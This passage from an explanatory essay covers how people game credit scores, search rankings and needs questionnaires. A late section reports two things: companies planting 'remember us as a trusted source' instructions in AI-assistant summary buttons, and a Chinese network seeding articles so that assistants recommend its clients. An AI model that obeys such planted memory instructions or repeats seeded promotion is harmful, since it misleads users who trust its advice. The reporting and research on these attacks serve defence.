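About 35% of people had at least one authorised-user account, and these accounts raised their scores by only half a point on average. But a rented account is better than a typical one, so Avery and colleagues added an imaginary card to every file and scored everyone again. The card dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They took its age and limit from the 90th percentile of real accounts, to estimate roughly the most that anyone could gain.

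| Type of credit file | Average score before | Average gain | Gain in FICO points, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 110 |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 95 |
| Three to five accounts | 42.8 | 9.6 | 50 |
| Six to ten accounts | 48.1 | 6.0 | 30 |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 | 15 |
| Two or more late payments in past two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 30 |
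| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 |

A borrowed history helps people most when their own files contain little. It helps much less when they have a long record, and it does little to hide a bad one. Of subprime borrowers, whose low scores mark them as high risks, 28% moved up at least one risk category. Half of those with two accounts or fewer did, compared with only 8% of those with two or more recent late payments, though the groups overlap.

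Avery and colleagues found that people with starting scores in the low 40s gained the most, almost 13 points, while those with the very highest scores lost about a point. Part of the reason for the loss is that the model used a separate formula for people with at most two accounts. An extra account could move someone from that group into one where they compared badly with the others.

These figures show what piggybacking could do, but they don't measure how many people had tried it. Avery and colleagues did not attempt to count them, because paid arrangements are difficult or impossible to identify in the bureaus' records.

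They also rebuilt the model without any authorised-user accounts, to see what harm that defence would do. The average authorised user lost only 0.3 points. Married women lost slightly more than married men (0.28 points against 0.04) but still had higher scores. By 2003 married women had as many accounts of their own as married men, about 16.7 each, so the problem that led to Regulation B had largely disappeared.

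Removing the authorised-user accounts hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common measure of accuracy, is the largest gap at any score between the share of bad borrowers who fall below that score and the share of good borrowers who do. It was 57.1 percentage points with the accounts and 57.0 without them. For people with two accounts or fewer it fell from 42.7 to 40.2, and for married women from 63.5 to 62.1. For people with three to five accounts, the model did better without the authorised-user accounts. Excluding them would therefore have had little effect on accuracy overall, but the harm would have fallen mainly on people with short files who had joined a relative's card honestly. The scores of those with two accounts or fewer dropped by an average of 5.2 points, or about 26 FICO points.

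The data all predate 2007, when the piggybacking companies appeared. Most of the authorised users in the sample were presumably relatives of the account holder, so the study measures how useful the accounts were before there was a market in them. If a large share of the accounts had been rented, the model might well have predicted better without them, which is the kind of breakdown Goodhart's law describes.

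### Fair Isaac changes course

Fair Isaac planned to exclude authorised users' accounts. Kiplinger's *Sharing Your Credit History With a Child* told parents that in September, apparently of 2007, the company would stop letting authorised users benefit from someone else's history, because it wanted to end piggybacking. That November, a *Washington Post* column was headlined "Reprieve for the 'Piggybackers'". By 2010, according to Avery and colleagues, Fair Isaac had changed its formula to give the accounts less weight rather than exclude them.

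Regulation B probably explains Fair Isaac's retreat. It requires lenders, who are Fair Isaac's customers, to consider spouses' accounts, and excluding every authorised user would have excluded spouses. Exclusion was still possible, though, as VantageScore, a rival to FICO, left out authorised-user accounts altogether at the time.

Avery and colleagues did not test a reduced weight, so their study can't show how well Fair Isaac's compromise worked. More recent figures suggest that joining someone's card now does little for an adult who already has a credit record. LendingTree, a loan comparison company, looked at about 5,000 people with scores between 620 and 659 who became authorised users in the winter of 2024–25. Among those whose utilisation fell, from an average of 56.7% to 38.2%, the average score rose only from 639 to 642. Among those whose utilisation rose, presumably because they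 had joined a card with a large balance, the average score fell from 639 to 605. LendingTree had no comparison group, so other changes in these people's finances may explain part of either result.

Lenders can defend themselves by asking for evidence. A mortgage lender, for example, can ask for bank statements that prove the applicant paid the card bills. This takes time, and an honest spouse who paid from a joint account may struggle to prove who paid what.

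### Parents who lend their history for free

Many people get the same benefit from their parents for free. Money (2026) reports that researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied 16 years of credit data and called the practice "nepo credit". About 16% of 21-year-olds were authorised users, almost twice the share in 2010. Young authorised users scored about 30 points higher than others their age. The gain ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account.

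That is much more than the three points in LendingTree's data, but the two findings are compatible. A 21-year-old usually has a very short credit file, and short files also gained the most in the Federal Reserve simulation.

With their higher scores, authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely than others to be approved for a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers roughly estimated that a credit score 30 points higher would save a borrower $13,265 in interest on a 30-year, $350,000 mortgage.

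Later, the authorised users proved riskier than their scores implied. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who had started with the same score on their own record. For those who had inherited the longest histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Money does not give the rate for the comparison group, so it is hard to tell how large the relative increases are. After a few years the authorised users' scores dropped to a more realistic level, but by then many had their loans.

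This can be true even though Avery and colleagues found that authorised-user accounts made predictions slightly better. A young person whose parents have a good record may well be a safer borrower than one about whom the lender knows nothing, perhaps because the parents would help in a crisis. If so, the account contains some information, but it is a mistake to count 20 years of the parents' payments as if the child had made them. Fair Isaac would then be right to keep the accounts and give them less weight, though this doesn't settle how much less.

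Whether parents who add a child to their credit card are gaming the score depends on whether the child learns to use credit. One father told Fortune (2023) that having access to the card had taught his son how credit cards work and why to pay the bill in full, which is improvement rather than gaming. A parent who adds a child but keeps the card in a drawer is doing for free what piggybacking companies do for a fee. The credit report looks the same whether or not the child learns anything.

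The free version is also easier for some families to get. In the 2003 sample, 39.5% of white people had an authorised-user account, compared with 19.9% of Black people. The law article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* treats joining a relative's established account as one of the privileges that let some people start building a credit history. The advantage can last. *Born to be Subprime*, by Bach, Campa and colleagues, links inherited histories to higher first scores, and first scores to whether people have a mortgage later on.

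### Disputes and phone bills

Credit repair companies try to remove negative entries from credit reports. US law lets consumers dispute any entry they believe is wrong. The bureau must then investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete any disputed entry it cannot verify. This protection is important, especially for people with few accounts, because one mistake can affect them greatly.

Disputing an entry also works when the entry is correct. A borrower who missed three payments can dispute them anyway and hope that the lender does not reply in time. If the entry disappears, the score goes up even though the borrower's habits have not changed. This is plainly gaming, and unlike paying a bill early, it usually involves a false statement. Several credit repair companies that charge $69 to $149 a month advertise next to Money's article about inflated credit scores. One advert offers "unlimited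 disputes to all three credit bureaus", which is more than a borrower with a single error would need.

Adding bill payments is different, because the evidence is real. Experian Boost, a service from one of the credit bureaus, lets people add their phone and Netflix payments to their credit files. Experian executives have said this raises the average customer's score by 13 points on FICO 8, a widely used version. Signing up doesn't make a borrower more reliable, so strictly speaking this isn't improvement either. It shows the lender something relevant that was already true, much as a lawyer does by pointing out the decisive clause in a contract. But people choose whether to take part, and those who pay their phone bills late have little reason to. The extra evidence is therefore one-sided, and lenders may learn less from it than they would if everyone's bills counted.

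Genuine improvement, such as paying off debt, is slower and can go wrong. Some lenders sell credit-builder loans, in which the borrower makes the payments first and receives the money at the end. Burke, Jamison and colleagues, in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, ran a randomised study of one such loan and found no average effect on credit scores. The extra monthly payment also caused some people to fall behind on loans they already had. Borrowers who want a higher score therefore have reason to prefer a single well-timed card payment.

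### Optimisation as a correction

Some people would object to calling any of this gaming because the scores are already unfair. Parts of this argument are well supported. *Credit Scores* cites an official estimate that 11% of American consumers have no score, most of them young, on low incomes or from minorities. The paper also found that 22% of subprime borrowers default at a rate typical of the category above, so they pay for a risk they don't pose. If one of these borrowers rents a good history, their score may become more accurate.

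However, a rented history does not distinguish those borrowers from riskier ones. The same study found that another 15% of subprime borrowers behave like the category below, and they can pay a piggybacking company just as easily. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes research finding that scores understate the risk of default for some groups as a whole, but put people with perfect repayment records at a disadvantage. Raising everyone's score would help those people but make the predictions for the rest even worse.

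Adding phone bills to people's credit files would help more than letting them rent a place on a stranger's card, because the bills are evidence about the borrower. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that scores are less precise for historically under-served groups, mainly because their files contain so little. It estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half.

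A more radical defence of the borrowed score is that it could become partly accurate. The law article *Credit Reporting’s Vicious Cycles* argues that even perfectly accurate scores trap people, because a low score leads to an expensive loan and an expensive loan is harder to repay. On that view, a borrower who gets a cheaper mortgage through piggybacking becomes somewhat safer, so gaming the score leads to real improvement. The default figures for young authorised users don't settle this, because they compare people who started with the same score and so presumably got similar terms. The test would be to compare how authorised users repaid their loans with how the same people would have repaid more expensive ones.

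## Search engines and two decades of ranking manipulation

A search engine is supposed to put the page most useful to the person searching first. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a search engine seldom learns so clearly whether a page was useful. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who evaluate search engines in practice use clicks and outside raters' opinions of whether a page is on topic instead. A page can do well on both measures without helping anyone.

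Websites also compete with each other directly. Any number of students can get a 6, but only one page can come first in a search. If a site's rivals manipulate their rankings, the site drops even though its own pages are as good as before.

### Keywords and white text

Search engines in the mid-1990s ranked pages mainly by the words on them. A page that often used the searcher's words, especially in its title, was probably about the subject of the search. This made word use a reasonable proxy for relevance while people wrote pages only for human readers.

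Suppose a florist wants to rank first in search results for "cheap flowers". The florist can repeat the phrase 200 times at the bottom of the page, which is called keyword stuffing. Customers would find this odd, so the florist hides the text from them by making it white on a white background. The search engine still reads the text, and the page appears to be entirely about cheap flowers. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, dates hidden text to about 25 years ago and notes that people now hide text for AI systems in résumés and court filings.

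Google's spam policies still prohibit both practices. The hidden-text rule applies to text hidden solely to manipulate search engines, and it needs that qualification because honest sites hide text too. Some collapse long answers until the reader clicks on them, and others include descriptions that only a blind visitor's screen reader picks up. A program can easily detect hidden text, but it has to infer whether the site hid it to manipulate rankings.

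### PageRank and the link farm

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted a ranking signal that a site's owner could not simply type into a page. In the late 1990s, as students at Stanford, they proposed PageRank, which treats a link from one page to another as a vote. Votes from important pages count for more, and a page that links to many others divides its vote among them. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes PageRank as the basis of early search engines.

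If pages B₁, B₂ and so on link to page A, the score of A is

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(B₁)/L(B₁) + PR(B₂)/L(B₂) + …)

N is the number of pages on the web, and L(B₁) is the number of links on page B₁. The constant d, usually 0.85, is the chance that an imaginary reader follows a link on the current page instead of jumping to a random page on the web. PageRank is the share of time this reader would spend on each page in the long run. Each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, so a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates until they settle.

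The weakness is in the first term, which gives every page (1 − d)/N even if nobody links to it. Anyone can create pages. A link farm is a set of pages created only to pass their votes to a target.

Say the farm has k pages, each with no incoming links and a single outgoing link, to the target. Each farm page has a score of (1 − d)/N and passes d times that amount on. If the target has no other incoming links and none of its score flows back to the farm, its score is

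(1 − d)/N + k × d × (1 − d)/N = (1 − d)/N × (1 + dk)

With d = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the last bracket is 1 + 850, so the target scores 851 times as much as an unlinked page. This assumes that nothing flows back. If the target linked back to all 1,000 pages equally, part of its score would return to it repeatedly, and it would score about 3,067 times as much as an unlinked page.

PageRank therefore made manipulation harder than typing a phrase 200 times, but still not very hard. An isolated farm is fairly easy to spot, because real websites rarely have links from 1,000 pages that no other site links to. Buying links from established pages is harder to detect and takes fewer links. A page that scores 10,000 times the minimum and has ten outgoing links passes as much score through each one as the whole farm does.

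### J.C. Penney's dresses

In February 2011, David Segal wrote in *The New York Times* about a well-documented case of paid links. For months, including the Christmas shopping season, the American department store J.C. Penney had come first or nearly first on Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". For "Samsonite carry on luggage", it ranked above Samsonite's own website. The newspaper asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist in New York, to find out how J.C. Penney had ranked so high.

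Pierce looked at which sites linked to Penney's. He found 2,015 pages containing phrases such as "evening dresses" or "little black dress", each linked directly to Penney's page for dresses. Many of the sites had nothing to do with clothes. Some were about snoring or diamond drills, and many seemed abandoned. Search engines treat the text of a link as a description of the page it leads to, so Google could count each link as a vote for Penney's page on the phrase it used.

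The *Times* sent its evidence to Google, whose head of web spam, Matt Cutts, confirmed that the links broke the company's rules. Google then took "manual action", meaning its staff demoted the site themselves instead of leaving it to the algorithm. Penney was still first for "Samsonite carry on luggage" at 7 p.m. on a Wednesday, and by 9 p.m. it was 71st. It fell from first to 68th for "living room furniture" in the same two hours. Its average position across 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February.

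Penney said it had not authorised or known about the links, and it dismissed its search consultants, SearchDex. Segal did not establish who had paid for the links. Penney bore the penalty regardless of who had paid, and Google lifted it after about three months.

Google missed the links even though they had been in public view the whole time, and a newspaper found them with the help of an expert it hired. Google had already caught sites connected with Penney breaking its rules three times, most recently the previous November, but had not gone back to check whether they had stopped. Penney was a sensible result for "dresses", so most shoppers had no reason to complain. Any harm was mainly to the shops that would otherwise have been on the first page, and they could not see why they weren't.

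### Panda, Penguin and after

Less than two weeks after the article, Google released Panda, a change to its ranking system that demoted sites with large amounts of thin or copied writing. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) calls it Google's first major publicly announced update. Panda mainly targeted content farms, businesses that produced articles in bulk on whatever people were searching for.

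Google's Penguin update followed in April 2012 and demoted sites with manipulative links. Because site owners can't control who links to them, a business could in principle buy bad links to a competitor's site to get it demoted. Later that year Google gave owners a way to disown links. In 2016 it changed Penguin to ignore most bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. Ignoring a bought link removes its benefit without hurting a site that was framed, but a buyer who gets caught loses only the price of the link.

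Google also got better at judging what pages were about. *The enshittification of online search?* describes how RankBrain, from 2015, and later the language model BERT helped Google interpret what searchers meant, which made repeating an exact phrase less useful.

Manipulators moved on to methods that still worked, such as borrowing another site's reputation. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a respectable medical website that hosts a poor page promoting online casinos. The page ranks well because of the medical articles around it. Google banned this practice in March 2024. Its current policies also ban buying a lapsed web address for its old reputation, such as that of a former primary school, and filling it with casino pages. Another rule bans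 producing pages in bulk mainly to rank well, whether a person or an AI system writes them.

Fifteen years after Panda, Google was still dealing with pages that people mass-produce for search engines. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, counts four spam updates between January and early October 2026. Lily Ray, the search consultant in the headline, predicted on 4 October that a much larger change was close. Google released a core update, a broad revision of its ranking, in November. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compares it to Panda and advises site owners to look for losses in sections built from templates.

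### How much gets through

Google publishes little about how well its updates work, so Bevendorff and colleagues measured the results from outside. They wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones", covering products as obscure as anvils. They collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a service that passes them on. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by their words, much as early search engines did.

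Bevendorff and colleagues paid particular attention to affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader follows them and buys something. An affiliate link doesn't make a review bad, but it gives the site's owner a reason to care more about ranking than about testing products. They also classified the websites that appeared most often. In their classification, a "review farm" produces large numbers of shallow buying guides, and a spam site has no genuine editorial content.

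| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Review farms among the most common sites | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Spam among the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Authentic review sites among the most common | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

In a large sample of the web, only 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often on Google, a quarter were review farms or spam, and only one seriously tested products.

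ChatNoir's low spam figure is surprising, since it is by far the simplest of the four search engines and should be the easiest to fool. One likely reason is that nobody tries to fool it, because ranking first on a research engine doesn't help sell products. It also searched a fixed collection of popular pages, which may have contained less spam. If the first explanation is right, a crude proxy can beat a sophisticated one as long as nobody has a reason to game it, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

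Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and the number of affiliate links was −0.99, but it was calculated from the averages at each of 20 positions, and averaging hides most of the differences between individual pages. The number of affiliate links on a given page was a poor predictor of its rank.

Google's updates often removed spam sites from the results within two weeks, but affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next update. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so the study does not support a simple yes to the question in its title. But the vocabulary of the pages became less varied on all the search engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues read as a sign of falling quality.

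The study has limits. The researchers chose product reviews because they expected the problem to be worst there, so the figures don't describe other searches, such as those for train times. Repetitive wording is also only a proxy for poor writing. The two people who classified the sites agreed on 76% of them, but in seven cases one called a site a review farm and the other called it a magazine. If two researchers looking carefully can't tell which a site is, it is presumably hard for Google's software too.

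### Why the contest never ended

Google describes many of the things it looks for but not how much each one counts, and it keeps changing them. Bevendorff and colleagues recorded eleven substantial updates during their study. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for honest owners to work out why their site has dropped. They hire consultants, who can compare many sites. Ray told readers that she had spent most of 2026 looking for patterns across hundreds of sites that Google's changes had hit. A florist with one website can't do that, so secrecy hides the rules from amateurs better than from professionals.

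Both can see the results, however. Anyone can change a page, wait for Google to read it again and search to see whether it has moved up. This lets people practise on the real assessor as many times as they like, whereas BABEL's makers had a practice website and a borrower applies for few mortgages. Companies called rank trackers automate the checking for thousands of search terms.

Google's policies forbid automated rank-checking. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has also shown altered results to suspected rank trackers, replacing the tracked sites with social media and forums. One tracker found this on 8% of its pages, and the tracking company Ahrefs put the figure at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. False feedback is a clever defence because people trying to manipulate rankings can no longer be sure which of their changes worked.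 But it also misleads honest businesses that pay a tracker to tell them whether customers can find them, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it reduces spam.

The number of people who make a living from this also matters. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* values the search engine optimisation (SEO) industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results had certainly been optimised. An update that defeats one technique brings consultants new business, because clients whose rankings fell want to know what to do next.

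Penalties have not deterred manipulation much, partly because they hurt established businesses more than spammers. Bevendorff and colleagues found that most of the spam sites they identified had already shut down by the end of their study, and an owner who expects a site to last only a few months has little reason to fear demotion. Google can also demote an established business before hearing its objections.

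News publishers made this complaint about the 2024 rule against borrowed reputations. Many earn money from sponsored sections and product reviews written by other companies, and one Google reviewer's decision could remove those pages from view almost overnight. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. According to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, Google stopped applying these manual penalties to searches in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from 30 August 2026.

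In those countries Google may now treat the sponsored section as a separate site and rank it on its own merits, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages. Site owners there also have a faster appeal process and, in some cases, mediation. There is a good case for the change, although ITIF presents it as a drawback of European regulation. If the problem is that a page benefits from a reputation it didn't earn, removing that benefit is enough, and a reviewer's mistake does less damage. Fair Isaac made a similar compromise when it kept authorised-user accounts in the score but gave them less weight.

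### The optimisers' case

People who work in SEO are right that they are not all manipulators. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) divides their techniques into "white hat", which search engine companies approve of, and "black hat", which they try to detect and punish. Much white-hat work consists of giving pages accurate titles, making them load faster and describing pictures in words, which also helps blind visitors. A faster page is better for anyone who visits it, so this work is improvement in the strict sense.

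An accurate title doesn't make an article any better, but it helps the search engine find out what is already there, much as a phone bill added to a credit file helps a lender assess the borrower. Bevendorff and colleagues call SEO "a double-edged sword" because it makes good pages easier to find but also pushes up bad ones. Google encourages SEO that helps people find good pages, and in a guide published in May, Google (2026) describes ordinary SEO practices as still "relevant and foundational" for its AI features.

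A study of medical websites by Schultheiß and colleagues, summarised by Bevendorff and colleagues, provides some evidence against the claim that optimisation generally goes along with quality. Users judged the more heavily optimised pages to be less expert, though lay readers may be wrong about expertise, and the best medical institutions may feel less need to optimise.

Whether a technique counts as white hat or black hat also depends on Google's rules, which can change. A publisher's sponsored review section was ordinary business in February 2024 but a possible violation in March. And once most competitors have good titles and fast pages, these no longer improve anyone's ranking, so a client who is paying to be first will want something more.

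### From rankings to answers

Many people now ask an AI assistant instead of reading a list of links. The assistant usually searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a single answer. People who used to work on rankings now try to get their clients into that answer, which they call generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

Some companies try to influence the assistant directly. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had spent 60 days examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant a recommendation. The companies had put buttons on their web pages that offered to summarise the page with the reader's AI assistant. Clicking the button opened the assistant and requested a summary, but also instructed it to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about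 a user from one conversation to the next, so the instruction could affect advice the user asked for weeks later.

All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add, and its makers marketed it as an SEO technique. Microsoft counted attempts, and it says their success varied between assistants and over time. It also says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but the instructions were explicit enough to leave little doubt about what the companies wanted.

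A less direct method is to publish many web pages for the assistant to find by itself. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a Chinese network that does this for paying clients. They ordered two articles about a company that did not exist, traced the accounts that published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same brands as those accounts. They counted an account as part of the network only if it showed signs of coordination, such as writing about an obscure brand within a day of several other accounts. In a sample checked by hand, 92.3% of the accounts that met this rule did belong to the network.

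Tang and colleagues identified 1,985 accounts on three platforms with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary products such as skin cream and liver tablets. Many of the accounts had names like those of news outlets. On Bilibili, where most of the accounts were found, the median account had nine followers. Hardly anyone was reading the articles, but that didn't matter if they were written for machines.

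Tang and colleagues then put shopping questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2% if copies on other sites are counted, and to 20% if every page that mentions the client is counted, though some of those pages are honest coverage. For Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, the network's accounts had written 18% of the cited pages. Wenxin often cites Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network was active. When asked to rank makers of road bikes, Wenxin twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client of the network, and the network's accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand.

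In a second test, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of their answers and the leading brand in the same category in 68%. The clients' rate is high for little-known brands, but the test doesn't prove that the articles caused it. Some clients may be popular for other reasons, and those that published more articles were not named more often. A Chinese television programme in March 2026 provides better evidence of cause. In it, a GEO service got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind within days. Because the product didn't exist, it had no existing popularity that could explain the recommendation.

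In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, though PPC Land (2026) notes that this added no new rules. Ray's measurements suggest that Google's AI answers already discount the most obvious self-promotion. Ray ran 100 searches for business software and looked at companies that had published "best of" lists ranking themselves first. When Google's AI answers cited those lists, they left the company out of their recommendations 83% of the time. The sample is small, and Ray sells advice to companies in this position. If the finding holds more widely, it would explain why clients pay for praise from accounts that look independent.

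*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports, based on a Cornell Tech paper, that such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. One reason is that content gets copied. Most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested reached the Chinese network's articles through copies on other websites, so removing the original accounts would have left much of the material in place.

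The network also adapted after the television programme, which had used ranked lists as its example. The share of its Bilibili articles titled as rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% the following September, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle brand kept its rankings through the summer, then dropped most of them in early September, around when Chinese regulators named this kind of marketing in a bulletin. Tang and colleagues can't show that the bulletin caused the change. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then claimed to explain the brand's true standing.

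## Coached answers to questionnaires on crime risk, homelessness and poverty

A person may be able to change a questionnaire score just by answering yes instead of no. That is easier than moving a web page up Google's results, which requires buying links, publishing articles or at least hiding some text. Whether a false answer works depends largely on whether anyone checks it against a record.

COMPAS, the VI-SPDAT and SISBEN all turn answers about a person's life into a score. American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, so offenders want a low score. Homelessness services use the VI-SPDAT to decide whom to help first, so people seeking help want a high score. Colombia's SISBEN measures poverty, and families with low scores qualify for subsidised health insurance and other aid. The three systems differ in how much anyone checks the answers.

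### COMPAS and the defendant's own account

COMPAS draws on the offender's criminal record and an interview. *State v. Loomis*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the court case of the same name, explains that the formula is a trade secret of its developer, Northpointe. Judges and defendants see the risk estimates but not how the answers produced them.

One of the two sources is easier to change than the other. Denying an earlier conviction is pointless when the official asking already has the record. Answers about friends, drug use or attitudes are much harder to check, and for some no record exists.

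COMPAS checks these answers partly with validity scales, sets of test items that detect exaggerated, defensive or random answers. One scale detects defensiveness, such as a claim never to have disliked anybody. The other detects answers so inconsistent that the person probably wasn't reading the questions. Both should catch clumsy attempts to game the questionnaire, but a defendant coached to admit a few ordinary faults could presumably pass. Psychologists have studied this kind of coaching in experiments with other tests.

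The leading case on COMPAS raised a different worry, that the score might be wrong in a way that hurts the defendant. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge relied partly on a COMPAS assessment included in a background report, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using a secret formula violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

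The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in 2016. It reasoned that because COMPAS uses only public data and data that the defendant provides, Loomis could have denied or explained any of the information, and so could have verified its accuracy.

This works fairly well for the criminal record, where a defendant may notice a conviction that belongs to somebody else, although correct inputs don't show that the formula weighs them sensibly. In the interview, the defendant both supplies the answers and checks them, so a lie about drug use can pass the check as long as the form records it correctly.

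The court also required COMPAS scores to carry five written warnings: the method is secret, scores rest on group data, nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, studies had raised questions about racial bias, and its makers designed it for decisions after sentencing. None of the warnings mentions that defendants supply some of the information themselves. The court did limit the damage a misleading score could do by barring judges from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, warnings are unlikely to have much effect because people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it.

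### What defence lawyers advise

Lawyers do prepare clients for such interviews, at least by explaining the risks. The National Legal Aid & Defender Association's *Risk & Needs Assessments* (2015), a guide for public defenders, covers risk questionnaires in general and focuses mainly on self-incrimination. A defendant who answers a question about illegal drugs may be confessing to a crime, and the answer could be used in a prosecution, a custody dispute or an immigration case. The guide therefore recommends that every defendant be told about the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination before answering, unless a binding agreement stops the authorities from using the answers that way.

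However, if a defendant declines to answer, the report to the judge may describe them as uncooperative, and a judge without a completed assessment may be less willing to grant probation. Jail staff may assess defendants before they meet a lawyer, so some never get to weigh these risks. The guide recommends that chief defenders push for defendants to see a lawyer first. It also advises lawyers to check that the assessor filled in the form correctly. For example, some assessors count a revoked probation as a conviction and others don't, so the same record can produce different scores.

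The guide gives no advice on rehearsing answers or on which ones lower the score. Neither it nor the comment on Loomis describes anybody coaching a defendant for COMPAS, so the idea that this happens is conjecture. It is plausible because defendants have a strong motive and may know others who have had the same interview. They can also guess, without knowing Northpointe's formula, that denying a drug habit looks better than admitting one. One way to test the idea would be to compare the answers of defendants assessed before and after meeting a lawyer.

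Defendants may not even know whether a high or a low score would help them. According to the guide, special courts that order treatment instead of prison work best for people at high risk of reoffending, and defenders can cite this research to get such clients admitted. A high score could therefore help a defendant who is hoping for treatment, but it would hurt one whose judge thinks high risk calls for prison.

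A more thorough defence against coaching is to drop the interview. The guide notes that Kentucky and a growing number of states assess defendants before trial without one. It lists the six factors that studies have most often found to predict trouble before trial. Four should be in court records: missed court dates, earlier convictions, the current charge and other pending charges. The other two are employment and drug abuse. The guide elsewhere cites research that unemployment predicts little, so dropping the interview may not reduce accuracy much. Coached answers can't change a criminal record, but records have their own bias. Police arrest Black and Latino people for drug offences at disproportionate rates, so a record may reflect policing as much as the defendant's conduct.

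### Seventeen points for a home

The VI-SPDAT, or Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, relies on the interviewee's own account much more than COMPAS does. The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released it in 2013, after the US government told local homelessness services to adopt a standard way of deciding who needed help most. It was free, and the interviewer needed no training. By 2015, services in at least 39 states were using it.

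Version 2 for single adults takes about seven minutes and awards up to 17 points, some of which are listed below (OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions, *Vulnerability Index*, 2015).

| What the interviewer asks about | Answer that earns a point |
|---|---|
| Age | 60 or over |
| Where the person usually sleeps | Anywhere except a shelter, transitional housing or a safe haven |
| Hospital visits, ambulance rides, crisis services, contact with police and nights in jail over the past six months | Four or more in total |
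| Legal trouble that could lead to jail or fines, or make renting harder | Yes |
| Planned activities that make the person happy | No |
| Ability to wash, change clothes and get food and water | No |
| Skipping medicines, misusing them or selling them | Yes |

People who score 0–3 get no housing help. Those who score 4–7 are assessed for rapid re-housing, which usually means temporary help with rent. Those who score 8 or more are considered for permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with services.

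A small difference in an answer can change whether a person qualifies for housing help. Suppose a 45-year-old has been sleeping in a shelter for eight months after a relationship ended, owes money to a former landlord and has no activities to look forward to. These answers score three points. Three visits to an emergency room add nothing, because it takes four contacts with emergency rooms, police or similar services to score a point. If the person then remembers that a police officer once told them to move along, that counts as the fourth contact, and the total rises to the four points needed for rapid re-housing.

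Some answers also count twice. One yes in each of the groups on physical health, mental health and substance use earns three points, plus a fourth for having all three problems. Those four points are half the score needed for permanent supportive housing.

For most of the questions, it is fairly obvious which answer suggests greater need. The official instructions require interviewers to stress that people should not feel there is a "correct or preferred answer", even though the scoring sheet awards each point for a particular answer.

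### How people learned the answers

A survey published by Minnesota Housing, a state agency, asked 286 people involved in the state's system what they thought of the VI-SPDAT. One respondent had seen three people huddled together at a shelter, where one who had already taken it was telling the other two how to get a higher score. Another wrote that people knew others who had got housing and had heard how to answer. A third feared that some clients had figured out the questions and were exaggerating to compete for points, but added that most people had been pretty honest.

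These are anecdotes, and the survey didn't measure how common coaching was. They are still better evidence than the sources on COMPAS provide, because at least one person saw coaching happen. The setting also made coaching easy, since people waiting for housing spend time together and many have taken the same short test.

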